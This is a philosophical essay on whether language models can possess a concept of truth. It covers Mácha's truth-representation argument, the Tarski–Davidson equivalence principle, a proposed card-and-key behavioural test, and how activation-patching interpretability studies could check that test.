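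Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that models cannot have a concept of truth because they have nothing to apply it to. Truth and falsity belong to propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France, while a model assigns its lists of numbers to tokens. Mácha distinguishes the truth source problem, that nobody reliably marks the true statements in a model's training text, from the truth representation problem, that a model could not represent those statements properly as true even if someone marked them. He thinks the second problem explains why models invent claims that appear nowhere in their training text, and that it makes them worse off than a human bullshitter, who understands the standard he ignores.

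Mácha's best evidence comes from attempts to correct single facts. In a 2021 study, after researchers edited a model to name Windhoek as the capital of Namibia, it became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. Mácha infers that a model has no dedicated place to store a fact. He proposes giving each basic proposition its own vector.

The experiment shows that facts are entangled in a model's weights, but a system can represent a proposition without storing it separately. Mácha accepts that current models represent basic propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors. His objection is therefore to the format, and he would need to show why this format can't support a concept of truth. The probe results also count against him, because an activation at the end of a sentence can distinguish "Paris is in Japan" from "Paris is not in Japan" and so carries information about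 the whole sentence.

Mácha also rejects David Chalmers's suggestion that predicting text well may require true beliefs. He points out that the most probable statement can be false, as with the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains. That is right, but it doesn't rule out that a model could represent the difference between probable and true statements. Representing which writers repeat the myth would also help the model predict their text.

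### A question that needs the concept

The deflationist's example is a case of the equivalence principle:

"P" is true if and only if P

Any sentence can take the place of P. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain that Davidson took this form from the logician Alfred Tarski, who wrote it as "s is true in L iff p", where s names a sentence of the language L. Tarski used it to analyze truth, while Davidson took truth for granted and used it to explain meaning. Davidson thought that a competent speaker knows something of this form about each of endlessly many sentences, without having to put the knowledge into words. For example, English speakers know that "Montreal is in Canada" is true if and only if Montreal is in Canada.

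When we have the sentence in front of us, the principle makes "true" look unnecessary, because we could just say that Montreal is in Canada. We need the word to endorse something without repeating it, perhaps because we haven't heard it yet, as in "Whatever Anna tells you tomorrow will be true". A test should therefore use statements like this one.

Suppose a model has to fetch the key to a shed. It learns that exactly one of two keys, copper and silver, opens the shed, and that everything on card B is true. It then turns over card B and reads "The copper key opens the shed." To choose a key, it has to reason roughly as follows.

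1. Everything on card B is true.
2. Card B contains the sentence "The copper key opens the shed."
3. So "The copper key opens the shed" is true.
4. "The copper key opens the shed" is true if and only if the copper key opens the shed.
5. So the copper key opens the shed.

Step 4 applies the equivalence principle to infer a fact about a key from a fact about a sentence. But a model that believed everything it read would also choose copper. The test therefore needs versions that keep the card the same but change the information the model gets about it.

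| What the model learns about card B | Correct key | Choice if it believes whatever it reads | Choice if it follows popular belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on it is true. | Copper | Copper | Can't tell |
| Everything on it is false. | Silver | Copper | Can't tell |
| Everyone believes it, but everything on it is false. | Silver | Copper | Copper |
| Everyone rejects it, but everything on it is true. | Copper | Copper | Silver |
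| Everything on it is in blue ink. | Can't tell | Copper | Can't tell |

Only a system that separates truth from belief gets every row right. The model answers by choosing a key, so it never has to use the word "true". To test transfer, researchers could replace the sentence on the card with a sum, a statement about an invented place, or a sentence in another language. Davidson notes that the principle sounds less trivial when we state it in a different language from the sentence it is about. Similarly, if the card reads "Der kupferne Schlüssel öffnet den Schuppen", copying its words would not tell an English-speaking locksmith which key to bring.

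### Imitation and what an internal test would add

A capable model of 2026 would probably pass this test. Passing would be better evidence than giving a good definition of truth, but the model might instead have learned a separate pattern for each familiar kind of problem, as a pigeon can learn a separate rule for each picture. The training text contains many examples of people reasoning from the fact that someone told the truth, including puzzles about islanders who always lie.

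False-belief tests have the same weakness. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), models sometimes write in their reasoning that "this is a classic example of a false belief test", and a model that recognizes the test may also remember the usual answer. The paper's author doubts that this explains everything, because the models improved on other kinds of task too. But *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes a common finding that models stop doing well on such tests after small changes to the story.

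If a model kept passing new versions of the card test, the imitation hypothesis would gradually become less plausible. If the model handled every kind of sentence, a deflationist could say that it had the concept of truth, because on that view there is nothing more to having it. Someone who follows Povinelli would reply that a large enough set of patterns could produce the same answers. To decide between them, researchers would have to find out whether the same internal state produces the answers in every case.

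A recent experiment on belief shows how they could do this. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models had to complete a sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup's actual color. The clauses came in random order and both colors always appeared, so a model could not succeed by repeating the last color or the only one.

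The researchers then copied small parts of the model's internal state from one text into another. One part, which they call a value slot, held the color. Replacing it changed the answers about reality and about Anna's belief roughly equally, so the slot did not record whether the color was the real one or the one Anna believed. Other parts, which they call routers, determined which of the two colors the model reported. Copying a router switched the answer from the color Anna believed to the real one, or the reverse, without bringing in a color from the other text. The researchers found the same arrangement in three families of models.

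This is evidence that the models separate belief from reality internally as well as in what they write, but it isn't yet evidence that they have a concept of truth. "Reality" here is just what the text presents as real, and the task doesn't require the model to treat a sentence as something that can be true. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether these states count as beliefs.

The card test could use the same method. Using only cards about keys, researchers would record the model's internal state after it learns that everything on card B is true, and again after it learns that everything on it is false. They would identify the part that differs and copy it from one case to the other before the model reads the card. If the model then brings the other key, that part influences its conclusion. If the same swap also reverses its conclusions from cards about sums, invented places and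 German sentences, a single state has the same function as the word "true", whatever the sentence. If each topic needs its own swap, separate patterns are the better explanation.

The swap should leave the model's answers about what the villagers believe unchanged, since otherwise the state might represent general approval of the card. Researchers could also shift the activations for the card's sentence along a truth direction fitted to plain facts. If this changed the choice of key, it would connect the directions that probes find with reasoning about truth. Researchers would also have to check that the model normally relies on the state they found, because a search for an effective swap can find a state that the model never uses on its own. Steele and colleagues checked this by comparing their swaps with random ones and by removing the routers during ordinary runs.
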